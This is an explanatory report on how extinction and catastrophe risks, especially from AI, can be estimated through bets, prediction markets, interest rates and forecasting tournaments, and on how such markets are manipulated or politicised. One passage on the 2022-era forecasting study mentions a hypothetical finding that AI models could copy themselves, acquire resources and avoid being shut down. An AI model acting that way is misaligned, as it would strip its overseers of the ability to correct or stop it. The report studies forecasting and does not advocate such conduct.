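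Later bets have the same weakness. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) reports paying $250 to Greg Colbourn, who will owe him $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives to 2030. That is a return of at least 19% a year. Anyone who could borrow at 10% should prefer that to the bet, however sure they are of doom. In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, the other party put the risk of extinction at one in 10 million a year. Colbourn thought artificial general intelligence was at most five years away and had about a 90% chance of leading to doom. Both would have accepted a huge range of odds, so the odds they chose are weak evidence of the probability.

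Such bets also depend on trust. One of Caplan's readers pointed out that Caplan was taking on Yudkowsky's credit risk, and people who expect the world to end have little reason to save for repayment. An exchange open to strangers would have to require a security deposit. The pessimist then couldn't spend that money before the catastrophe, which brings back the original problem.

### Betting on the early steps

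Markets can also price smaller events that might lead to a catastrophe or resemble one, such as the use of a single nuclear weapon. Contracts on these events can settle within a year or two, while money still has value, and forecasters can build a track record on them.

Estimating the chance of large events from that of small ones requires a further assumption. Hanson (2007), in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, notes that the severity of many kinds of disaster seems to follow a power law, in which the chance of exceeding a given size is inversely proportional to that size raised to some power. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a war killing at least a million people has a 10% chance over some period. A war killing at least a billion is 1,000 times larger. If the power is 0.5, its chance is 10% ÷ 1,000^0.5, or about 0.3%. If the power is 1, its chance is 0.01%. A market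 could estimate the chance of the smaller war, but most of the uncertainty is in the power, and the largest disasters may not follow the pattern.

The missing payout can distort these prices too. The LessWrong post shows that a contract's fair price changes by the factor

(1 − chance of extinction if the event happens) ÷ (1 − overall chance of extinction)

where both chances refer to extinction before settlement. Suppose a nuclear exchange has a 10% chance, 30% of such exchanges would kill everyone before the contract paid, and nothing else could. The contract would sell for 7.2 cents. Events that make extinction less likely become overpriced in the same way. The post's own examples produce small effects. It estimated that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which would slow AI development by disrupting the supply of chips, should have been worth 9.27 cents in 2025 rather than 9. Contracts that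 pay out quickly largely avoid the distortion.

*Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience*, by a forecaster at the risk-monitoring group Sentinel, proposes using markets like these to trigger action. One hypothetical version would have 100 questions about AI on Polymarket, each with $1 million of liquidity. A funder might also promise to release $100 million once an AI-enabled cyberattack had caused more than $1 billion in damage, or earlier if a trusted forecast of such an attack reached 5%. The article acknowledges that a list of named threats may miss the real one. If governments prepare well for biological weapons, for example, an attacker may choose something else. Low prices on all the listed precursors are therefore only limited evidence of safety.

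### A ticket to the shelter

Robin Hanson suggested trading something that becomes more valuable as a disaster approaches. In *Refuge Markets*, he imagined a shelter stocked with food and power, and tickets that each reserved a place in it on a particular future date. People would trade the tickets years in advance. The holder's reward would be a better chance of survival, so nobody would need to collect a payout afterwards.

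*Compare Refuge, Resort* refines the idea. Hanson cites a $2 million shelter that could support 36 people for four years, at less than $14,000 per person per year. An equally basic hotel with no protection would stand next to it. Rising incomes or interest rates should affect ticket prices for both, so he proposes measuring danger by the ratio of the two prices. Some tickets could be valid only if a government adopted a certain policy, such as a programme to cool the climate artificially. If shelter tickets were worth less relative to hotel tickets with the programme than without it, that would indicate that traders thought the programme reduced the risk.

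The ratio still doesn't give a probability. Suppose a hotel ticket costs $1,000 and a shelter ticket costs $2,000. Buyers will pay the extra $1,000 for the chance that the shelter saves them. That chance is 0.1% if they value their survival at $1 million, and 1% if they value it at $100,000. Changes in the ratio might be informative, but its level depends on how much buyers value their survival, which nobody observes.

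Hanson acknowledged other complications, including the supply of shelter places and the risk that holders couldn't reach the shelter in time. One reader objected that people in power would confiscate the tickets in a crisis. Hanson replied that the pricing works as long as there is a substantial chance that the shelter will honour tickets. Comparisons between policies would go wrong only if that chance depended on the policy. The scheme also can't measure dangers that no shelter would survive. For example, the risk of a hostile AI adds nothing to the price of a place if the AI would kill people inside the shelter as surely as those outside. Hanson called the proposal "silly perhaps", and it is hard to see who would pay for enough shelters to support an active market.

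### Rewarding agreement

Two newer methods don't require waiting for the event. In reciprocal scoring, which Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed in 2021, forecasters work in separate groups and earn more the closer they come to another group's forecast. If a forecaster expects the other group to study the same evidence carefully and reach the right answer, her best strategy is to look for the right answer herself. The organisers can pay her immediately, even for a question about 2100. Karger and colleagues have since used the method in a forecasting tournament on extinction.

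*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) reviews an experiment in which Karger and colleagues randomly assigned people to reciprocal scoring, to ordinary scoring against known answers, or to a group that was simply asked for its views. Reciprocal scoring produced significantly more accurate answers than simply asking. It was slightly less accurate than ordinary scoring, but that difference could have been due to chance. People in the two scored groups spent similar amounts of time and consulted similar numbers of sources. According to the review, participants may have thought they were predicting a more skilled group, which would have given them a stronger reason to be honest than predicting their equals. A second study, on an unobservable outcome, showed only that the method was practical.

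The method fails when a forecaster knows something the other group doesn't, or believes the other group is biased. In the earlier example of ten authors, the two who put the risk at 20% would earn more by answering close to 1% if they knew that most of their colleagues would give that answer. They would then have a financial reason to hide their view, whereas a consensus panel might only leave it out.

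Self-resolving markets try to reduce this problem by letting forecasters learn from one another. In the design by Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, people arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts and give their own. After each forecast, the market closes with a fixed probability. If that probability is 1%, the market collects 100 forecasts on average. The last forecast, f, then takes the place of the truth. Each earlier forecaster receives an amount proportional to

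f × ln(new ÷ old) + (1 − f) × ln((1 − new) ÷ (1 − old))

where "old" is the forecast she found and "new" is the one she left. This is Hanson's scoring rule with the final forecast in place of the outcome. If someone raises the estimate from 10% to 20% and the final forecast is 20%, the formula gives a gain of 0.044. If the final forecast is 10%, she loses 0.037. The last few people receive a flat fee, because too little new information arrives after them to judge their forecasts.

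Srinivasan and colleagues proved that honesty is each person's best strategy if everyone else is honest and enough informed people take part. The proof assumes that everyone is rational and risk-neutral, starts from the same beliefs before seeing any private evidence, and knows this about the others. It also assumes that forecasters have independent evidence, which experts rarely have. Experts on catastrophic risk don't all start from the same beliefs either, and disputes about AI seem to come largely from that difference. The final forecaster will have seen more opinions than anyone else, but those opinions may share an error, and no event will ever correct it.

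Participants could also all repeat the current forecast, whatever they know. The design discourages this by paying nothing for a forecast that leaves the estimate unchanged, but can't prevent it. Srinivasan and colleagues themselves warn that the probabilities of extreme outcomes may be hard to obtain with this design.

*Bets on an Extreme Future* describes a related approach, betting on how people will bet closer to the event. A contract sold today could pay out in 2031 according to the market's estimate at that time of the risk of a catastrophe by 2100. This shortens the wait to about five years and rewards traders for anticipating new evidence. But a catastrophe before 2031 would still leave the winners unpaid, and the 2031 estimate would have the same defects as one made today.

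### What interest rates can reveal

Governments and companies already trade promises to pay money decades from now. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that the price of those promises should reflect expectations about AI. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save today, and so do people who expect to be dead. If many people save less or borrow more, lenders can demand a higher real interest rate. In a simple version of the standard model,

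real interest rate ≈ impatience + annual chance of extinction + γ × expected growth

where γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Each extra percentage point of annual extinction risk adds about one point to the interest rate. This avoids the missing payout because a pessimist benefits by spending money now, much as Yudkowsky could spend Caplan's $100.

Chow and colleagues supported the growth part of the argument with data. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates on inflation-linked bonds tended to come before faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. They found similar results with a larger set of real rates, built from surveys of expected inflation in 89 countries. When they first published the argument online, real rates over 30 to 50 years were low, so they concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in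 that period or markets were badly underestimating it.

One objection is that people don't behave as the model requires. Caplan says he has never met a believer in AI doom who was borrowing heavily to enjoy the final years. Their restraint may be reasonable, since someone who thinks extinction is 90% likely still faces a 10% chance of having to repay the debt. But if even the most worried people don't change how much they save, their fears can't affect interest rates.

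Growth may not always raise interest rates either. *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, objects that "economic growth" can mean different things. People who expect AI to produce valuable new goods, such as a treatment for ageing, might save more now so they can afford them later.

Even if the theory is right, interest rates can't distinguish the best outcome from the worst. In *Pricing Transformative AI*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) show that "doom" and "bliss" (growth so fast that it ends scarcity) have identical effects on asset prices in their model, because saved money is useless after either. Share prices don't resolve this either, because, as Chow and colleagues point out, fast growth would raise future profits, but higher interest rates would make those profits worth less today.

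Andrews and Farboodi also examined 15 releases of AI models in 2023 and 2024. US government bond yields fell by an average of more than 0.12 percentage points around the release dates. In their model, this meant that each release had led investors either to lower their estimate of the annual chance of doom or bliss by about 0.13 percentage points or to expect less growth. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) repeated the analysis and found the same fall, but yields rose by about 0.10 percentage points around releases of models that anyone could download. With those included, the overall effect was hard to distinguish from zero. Other news also moves bond prices, so fifteen dates are too few to estimate investors' beliefs precisely.

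Real rates are no longer low. The 10-year US real yield was 2.91% on 2 December (EconoTimes, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, 2026), and the 30-year real yield had come close to an 18-year high in August. Analysts disagree about the cause. Robertson's *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (2026) reports that many investors blame heavy borrowing by AI companies and governments. A strategist quoted in Yasmin's *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise* (2026) thought investors might be expecting a productivity boom, and Phillips's *Why the surge in bond yields could be a positive* (2026) cites a measure on which growth expectations were the main driver.

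Strategists at the bank ING tried to separate these influences and attributed about a fifth of the rise in long-term yields to AI, according to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026). They attributed 70% of that share, or about 14% of the whole rise, to expected productivity gains and 25% to company borrowing. Their breakdown did not include extinction. Real yields were also higher in the dot-com boom, when they reached 4%.

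Interest rates are most useful for testing extreme claims. Under the model, real rates would be about seven percentage points higher if investors thought AI had a 50% chance of killing everyone within ten years. A 10-year real yield of 2.91% is strong evidence that investors aren't acting on such a belief. The effect of a lower risk is hard to distinguish from ordinary price movements. A 3% chance of extinction by 2100 is about 0.04% a year, so it should add about 0.04 points to the interest rate. In November 2026 the 30-year yield fell by 0.185 points in six trading days.

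A direct bet on growth could help show whether a rise in real interest rates reflects expectations of rapid growth or of catastrophe. In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if US output per person grows by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. Growth is measured from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession doesn't count. At these odds, MacAskill's side breaks even on average if its chance of winning is 20%. If real rates rose sharply while the price of a publicly traded contract on the same question stayed low, expected growth would be a less likely explanation. Investors would still have to rule out government borrowing before treating the rise as a sign of expected catastrophe.

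## Have forecasters and experts agreed on the risk of extinction?

Forecasters can also estimate the risk of a catastrophe by debating it, without trading contracts or approving a text. The largest test of this approach was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, according to Williams in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* The institute hoped that discussion would bring the two groups' estimates closer together, but it barely did, and later evidence hasn't shown which group to believe.

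### Four rounds of argument

Participants first made their forecasts alone. Superforecasters then worked in teams with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts, before the organisers mixed the two groups. In the last stage, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise its own. Everyone estimated the chance of catastrophe and of extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Extinction was defined as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out how hard that would be to cause, since people in bunkers or on remote islands would survive most disasters.

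Team members voted on whose comments were most useful, and the winners received cash. For questions about dates after 2030, the accuracy prizes used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what others will forecast.

At the end of a forecasting tournament, the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6% and the median superforecaster put it at 1%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 20% and 9%. The table breaks down the extinction estimates by cause, using figures from Williams and from Rodriguez and Harris (2024). The latter source, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, is an interview with the institute's research director. The expert figures for each cause come from specialists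 in that field where the tournament had them.

| Cause of extinction by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Experts' figure ÷ superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| AI | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |
| Engineered pathogens | 1% | 0.01% | 100 |
| Nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% | 7 |
| Natural pathogens | 0.01% | 0.0018% | 6 |
| Asteroids and other non-human causes | 0.004% | 0.004% | 1 |

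The agreement in the last row rules out the simple explanation that experts exaggerate every danger. Karger thinks the groups agreed there because both could start from the same record of past impacts.

The figures for pathogens are the weakest. The institute feared that debating engineered diseases would spread dangerous ideas, so it asked about them only in surveys, and just seven biology specialists answered the final one. Their answers were also hard to reconcile. They gave engineered pathogens a far higher chance of ending humanity than the superforecasters did, yet their median forecast for the number of biological attacks killing more than 100,000 people by 2050 was zero, lower than the superforecasters'. Williams suggests that one or both groups may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates of the intermediate steps.

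Neither group was a fair sample. The institute recruited some experts through organisations that work on existential risk, and about 42% of the experts had been to a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that gives such risks high priority, compared with only 9% of the superforecasters. Three superforecasters told Karger that they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were wrong, so those who did join may have been more worried than most superforecasters.

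If a panel of experts and superforecasters were used to produce a single official figure, the result would depend largely on how many of each were chosen. If each group's estimate were weighted by its share of the members, a panel made up of 80% experts would report a 5% chance of extinction, and one made up of 80% superforecasters would report 2%.

### Why so few people changed their minds

The specialists' median for extinction from AI fell from 6% to 3% during the tournament, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap halved in percentage points, but the specialists' figure was still about eight times the superforecasters'. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that even this change might have been due to the news at the time rather than persuasion. About half of the experts also dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, which makes any change in the experts'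 median harder to interpret.

Some participants blamed the format. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, they described anonymous teams of about a dozen people, hastily written notes and replies that took more than a week to arrive. One had wanted to set up calls to find out why people disagreed. Dickens instead favours the explanation that people who gave very low figures didn't understand the problem of controlling advanced AI, though he admits he may be biased.

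The institute tested both ideas in a later study of 22 people, chosen because they disagreed about AI. The worried group put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. Participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and, in Karger's view, came to understand each other's arguments well, but their estimates hardly changed. A better format may help, but this result makes it unlikely that misunderstanding was the main obstacle to agreement.

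The study also looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and bring the two groups' estimates closer together. On average, the best of these would narrow the 25-point gap by only about one percentage point. One question was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics said such a finding would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave it only a 1% chance, so they expected the answer to change their estimate by almost nothing.

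Timing accounted for much of the dispute. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. Their estimates of the risk this century differed by a factor of 250. Over the next 1,000 years, however, the worried group gave a 40% chance of a very bad outcome from AI, such as extinction or the loss of half the population, and the sceptics gave 30%. This closer agreement could support similar long-term research on safety, but it isn't enough for a government to decide how urgently to act.

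Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that confirmation bias contributes to the disagreement, because people look more freely for evidence that supports their views when they can't be proved wrong for decades. Participants who were most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was. In the tournament as a whole, people who gave high estimates of the risk from AI tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and disease too, so part of the disagreement may be about how fragile the world is in general.

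The groups agreed more about how to divide resources among the risks. When the institute asked how they would allocate an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, both gave AI the largest share, according to Hadshar. They disagreed only about how to spend $50 billion in a world that had so far spent nothing on these risks. In that case, the superforecasters put nuclear war first in their final answers.

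### Who has been right so far?

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had been settled, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compared the forecasts with events. Both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

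| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts did better here because they expected faster change, but the same expectation made them less accurate on climate technology. They predicted that machines would capture 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters predicted 0.32 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. Over all the settled questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

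Neither forecasters nor experts did well against simple rules. Individual forecasters failed to beat a formula that assumed no change, or one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of all the forecasts improved accuracy a great deal, but still didn't beat the trend formula. A panel that publishes forecasts should therefore print the trend line beside them, so readers can see what the members' judgement has added.

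The institute had hoped to use short-term accuracy to judge whose long-term forecasts to trust, but accuracy had almost no correlation with estimates of extinction risk. Reciprocal scores, which measure how well people predict others' answers, did favour lower estimates. The top-scoring fifth of superforecasters put the risk of extinction through AI at 0.088%, and the corresponding five experts put it at 0.24%. But superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting one another's answers. They are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts together, so Hadshar warns that their scores may reflect how well they know one another rather than how well they forecast.

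The tournament's closing survey suggests that forecasters who underestimated AI's progress may also have underestimated its dangers, but that expecting faster progress would not bring them into agreement with AI specialists. When both groups assumed that AI able to replace human labour would arrive by 2070, the superforecasters' median estimate of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%. The specialists' median rose from 2% to 6%, which was still six times the superforecasters' figure.

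More recent surveys fit that pattern. In 2022 the experts expected advanced AI by 2046 and the superforecasters by 2060. In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reported a new panel's answers about a different milestone, AI that outperforms the top 10% of professionals in every mainly non-physical job. Both groups gave this a probability of around 80%. Assuming it comes this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Superforecasters also expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, two years before the experts did. The people and definitions differ from those of 2022, so the figures don't show individuals changing their minds, but they suggest that superforecasters no longer expect slower progress than experts. This is little reason to expect agreement on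 extinction, because the earlier study's worried and sceptical groups agreed about powerful AI and still differed enormously about its dangers.

### One in 20 or one in 15 million

The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates. Their median estimates were a 5% chance of extinction by 2100 and a 2% chance of extinction through AI, both between the superforecasters' figures and the experts'. The institute then asked people from the same sample again, this time giving them examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and having them complete the phrase "1 in X". The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction through AI, according to the institute's working paper, which titotal quotes in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*.

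Multiplied by 8 billion lives, the first answer implies an expected loss of 400 million people and the second about 530. The follow-up changed both the examples and the form of the answer, so it can't show which had the larger effect. People often stay close to numbers they have just seen, so percentages could draw them towards answers between 1 and 99, while mentioning lightning could draw them towards odds of millions to one. When the institute removed the rarest examples in a later test, several people chose the lowest figure still on the list, perhaps meaning only that the risk was very small.

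Examples of known risks can also improve a forecast. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies of a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than 1 in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000. This was one person answering one question, but researchers can repeat the exercise with any rare event whose frequency they know and choose the wording that produces the most accurate answers.

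Superforecasters should be harder to sway than the public because they use probabilities all the time, and many experts had settled views before the tournament. But when Karger spoke to Rodriguez and Harris in 2024, the institute hadn't repeated the experiment with superforecasters or experts. Even if the change in wording affected superforecasters a thousand times less than it affected the public, it would still have cut their estimates by a factor of several hundred.

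The Forecasting Research Institute has also had trouble with wording since then. Its *Introducing LEAP* describes the institute's newer panel as a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. The institute asked panel members what share of the panel would later say that a given scenario of AI progress had come true, but at first reported the answers as the probability of each scenario. It corrected the report after titotal and other readers pointed out the difference.

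### Is a bad number worse than none?

These results support the objection in AI as Normal Technology, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, that extinction through AI has no comparable past cases to base a probability on. They add that there is no well-tested theory to use instead. They also argue that a good forecasting record doesn't help, because the usual scores barely penalize people who exaggerate rare risks. Someone who says 1% when the true chance is 1 in 10,000 loses only 0.0001 on a Brier score each time the event fails to happen. Narayanan and Kapoor would prefer governments to choose policies that are worthwhile whatever the true risk is.

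Even a long record of similar cases may not be enough to estimate the risk of extinction. titotal describes a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, whose death tolls followed a power law, a pattern Hanson thought many disasters follow. Extending the pattern to the death of all humanity gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction through terrorism over 50 years. But the death tolls in the data span about three orders of magnitude, and the estimate depends on the pattern holding for another seven. A slight departure from the power law could make the chance 1,000 times smaller.

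Karger replies that officials who debate these risks already rely on unstated forecasts. Suppose, for example, that a government can spend $8 billion on a measure that would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth, and it values each of 8 billion lives at $1 million. The measure is worth the money if the risk is above 1 in 100,000. A government that accepts those assumptions but refuses to spend the money has acted as if the risk were lower than that, even if nobody has stated a figure.

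Even when a decision requires an estimate, that estimate can be unreliable. Karger suggests testing the decision against each group's figure and being cautious if the answer changes. In this example, the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3% for AI both support spending the money, so the government needn't decide between them, but the public's 1 in 30 million doesn't support it. For some decisions, then, how the survey asked the question matters more than the gap between experts and superforecasters.

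### An asteroid at 3%

In early 2025, few people disputed the estimated risk of a different danger, the asteroid 2024 YR4. Astronomers using a telescope in Chile had discovered it on 27 December 2024, and astronomers soon calculated that it might hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. It was between about 40 and 90 metres wide, large enough to devastate a city but not to threaten humanity. NASA's published probability of an impact passed 1% in late January and peaked at 3.1% on 18 February. Within a week it had fallen to 0.004%.

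The same process caused the rise and the fall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the asteroid could pass anywhere along a line 100 Earth-widths long, and that every point is equally likely. If the Earth lies on that line, the chance of a hit is 1%. New observations shorten the line to 33 Earth-widths with the Earth still on it, and the chance rises to 3%. When further observations shorten it to ten Earth-widths and the Earth is no longer on it, the chance drops to almost nothing. Astronomers said at the time that the figure would probably rise before it fell, as it had for the asteroid Apophis in 2004.

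Observatories around the world sent their measurements to a public database, and the European Space Agency and a group in Italy used them to make their own calculations, so nobody had to rely on NASA alone. The European figure peaked at 2.8%. Astronomers had also agreed in advance that a chance of impact above 1% for an object of this size would trigger an international warning, so no official had to decide whether to raise the alarm. The 2022 tournament had none of these advantages. Its participants shared no physical model, and no new measurement could move the two sides towards the same answer within weeks.

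The politics were also easier, because no industry stood to lose from the estimate and no government had to restrict anything. If the figure had stayed at 3% and countries had needed to pay for a mission to deflect the asteroid, or agree on which way to push it, the debate might have been more like the one over climate change. The published number also left out the human part of the risk. As titotal notes, scientists can estimate how often a huge asteroid will hit the Earth, but they have no comparable way to estimate whether people would manage to deflect it.

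## Can prediction markets be manipulated or politicised?

Nobody attacked the asteroid estimate because nobody stood to lose from it, but some people would pay to move prices on wars and elections. In experiments, small bets have shifted prices in small markets for at least two months, and in 2012 one rich trader apparently held the price steady in a large market for hours. Politicians can interfere at less cost by closing the market.

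### A market cancelled before it opened

In 2001 DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, began funding research on whether prediction markets could forecast events that matter to the military. Robin Hanson worked on one of the projects, the Policy Analysis Market. As Hanson recounts in *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive*, the market was to cover eight Middle Eastern countries. Every quarter, traders would forecast each country's military activity, political instability and economic growth, along with American military and financial involvement there. They could also bet on combinations, such as how withdrawing American troops from Saudi Arabia would affect stability there and what that would do to oil prices.

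The market had so many combinations that it needed an automated market maker. In an early trial without one, a dozen students made only about a dozen trades over several days. In later experiments with several trading systems, six traders set 255 prices in five minutes, and a market maker gave the most accurate results. The team had $50,000 to subsidise trading, so it limited each bet to a few tens of dollars. It planned to begin in September 2003 with 100 testers, each given $100, and to admit the public in January 2004.

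On 28 July 2003 two Democratic senators, Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan, attacked the project at a press conference. *Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan Hold News Conference* (2003) records Dorgan calling it "unbelievably stupid" and Wyden calling it "a federal betting parlor on atrocities and terrorism". They had found sample contracts on the project's website on events such as the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat and the overthrow of Jordan's king. Wyden feared that terrorists would bet to mislead the authorities, or to raise money from attacks they were planning. A speech in the Congressional Record, published by GovInfo, also warned that the market could give people an incentive to commit terrorism.

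The next day's newspapers repeated the senators' insults, and the Pentagon cancelled the programme that day, according to *Learning from Terrorism Markets* (Meirowitz and Tucker, 2004). Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, had learned of the plan from his morning paper on the way to a Senate hearing, where he promised to end it, The Washington Times (2003) reported. "I share your shock at this kind of program," he told the senators, according to the Southeast Missourian's *Pentagon dumps plan for futures market in Mideast terrorism*.

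Hanson says the central accusation was false because his team never planned to take bets on individual terrorist attacks. The sample contracts were illustrations in the faint background of a screenshot. He also says nobody in Congress asked whether the charge was true or whether the team could drop the offensive parts. Wyden admitted that he and Dorgan had relied only on the website, but said he had earlier written to ask for details and received no reply.

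Their suspicion had some basis. In a report to Congress that May, DARPA had described the wider programme in terms of predicting a biological attack on Israel. Nelson, a researcher with the University of Iowa's election market, later said that his group did want a market on terrorist attacks. Nextgov's *Is there a future for futures trading?* (2004) quotes him as wanting a small, secret one, with traders from the CIA, the FBI and perhaps Israeli intelligence. He thought secrecy would have avoided the image problem, although it would also have prevented the public from seeing the market's prices.

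The project's second weakness was that it belonged to an office run by John Poindexter, a retired admiral who had been convicted in the Iran-Contra scandal before a court overturned the convictions. The same office ran Total Information Awareness, a surveillance project so unpopular that the Senate had already voted to stop funding the whole office. The betting market gave opponents a vivid reason to end the office's funding. DARPA had spent about $600,000 on the market, which had not produced any public estimates.

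Paul Wolfowitz gave up the Pentagon's Policy Analysis Market within a day of the criticism. The critics didn't have to show that its prices would be wrong, and the record of earlier markets didn't save it. Nobody in government had a stake in the project, whereas dozens of governments help write the IPCC's reports and so have a reason to defend it when it is attacked.

Private betting continued after the cancellation. *Future imperfect* (Lahart, 2003), published by CNN/Money the next day, reported that the Dublin exchange Tradesports was already taking bets on whether anyone would find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq by the end of September. Its traders put the chance at 25%. The US government had gone to war over those weapons and would probably not have welcomed that figure from a market of its own.

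### Do manipulators pay for better prices?

Hanson argues that if terrorists or governments try to distort the price, their losses reward other people for learning the true risk. Suppose a contract pays $1 if an attack happens, the chance of an attack is 10%, and a manipulator pushes the price up to 30 cents. Anyone who knows the true risk can then sell the contract for 20 cents more than it is worth on average.

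*A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) presents a mathematical model in which traders know that a manipulator may be present but not what price he wants. The traders offset the manipulation they expect, so its average size has no effect on the price. Greater uncertainty about his aim can make prices more accurate on average, because it raises the profits of informed traders and so encourages more people to become informed.

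The first laboratory tests supported the argument. Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter paid some traders a bonus that rose with the typical price. The other traders knew that this gave some of them a reason to push the price up and allowed for it, so the manipulation failed. *Can Manipulators Mislead Market Observers?* added outsiders who had to judge an asset's value from its price. Some traders had a reason to mislead the outsiders and tried to, but the outsiders' forecasts were no less accurate.

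Porter then obtained the opposite result with different colleagues. In *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, Deck, Lin and Porter (2011) noted that the earlier manipulators had paid for their own trading losses, which a rich terrorist might not care about. In the new experiment, manipulators knew the true outcome, had plenty of cash and earned money only when observers backed the wrong outcome. Eight ordinary traders each had a clue that was right two times in three. If six clues pointed to the event, the price should have been 94 out of 100. The manipulators stopped the price from reflecting the clues and misled the observers.

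Deck and colleagues designed the experiment to favour the manipulators, and they ran only one session of each version. They found that unfilled offers to buy and sell stayed informative even when the prices of completed trades did not, so an exchange that publishes those offers gives readers some protection. But the subsidy argument evidently holds only if honest traders have enough money to take the manipulator's bets, or if the manipulator minds losing.

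### The $7 million trader

A real case occurred during the 2012 US presidential election. Rothschild and Sethi (2015), in *Trading Strategies and Market Microstructure*, obtained records of every trade in the election market on Intrade, the successor to Tradesports. One anonymous account bet only on Mitt Romney or against Barack Obama. It placed a third of all the money bet on Romney in the final two weeks, and lost $6.9 million.

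On the afternoon of election day, Intrade had standing offers to buy more than 40,000 Romney contracts at 28–30% and to sell more than 35,000 Obama contracts at 70–71%. As results came in, Obama's price rose on the rival exchange Betfair but hardly moved on Intrade. The trader spent more than $375,000 in 90 minutes that evening to keep it there. When he paused at about 9 p.m., Obama's price on Intrade quickly jumped to Betfair's level.

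Other people gained what the trader lost, as the subsidy argument predicts, but for several hours they couldn't correct the price. They had the right information, but buying enough Obama contracts to break through the ceiling would have taken more than $100,000. They had too little cash on Intrade and couldn't transfer more quickly.

The trader's motive is uncertain. He may have believed Romney would win, although Romney contracts were consistently cheaper on Betfair. Rothschild and Sethi found little sign that he was offsetting a risk in the stock market. They suggest that he may have wanted to make the race look closer to keep up donations, morale and turnout, and note that the effort cost less than a prime-time television advertisement. They doubt that it worked, because observers noticed the price gap between the two exchanges and discussed it online at the time. A question about catastrophe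 may trade on only one exchange, which would leave observers no second price to compare when checking for manipulation.

Intrade didn't last long afterwards. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives, sued it for accepting American customers. Intrade closed their accounts in December 2012 and stopped all trading the following March.

### How long does a false price last?

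We can't tell from one trader's bets what the price would have been without them. To estimate the effect of such bets, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, placed random bets in 817 markets on Manifold, a website where users traded in a currency they could turn into charitable donations. They pushed some prices up by five percentage points and others down by five, creating an initial 10-point gap, and left a third group of markets alone.

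| Time after the bets | Gap between the groups | Share of the effect gone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

Other traders corrected the prices quickly at first and then more slowly, partly because people learn from prices. A trader who thought an event was 40% likely and sees it priced at 45% may suppose that other traders know something he doesn't. Rasooly and Rozzi think the effects of their bets lasted because the bets were small enough to keep the price plausible.

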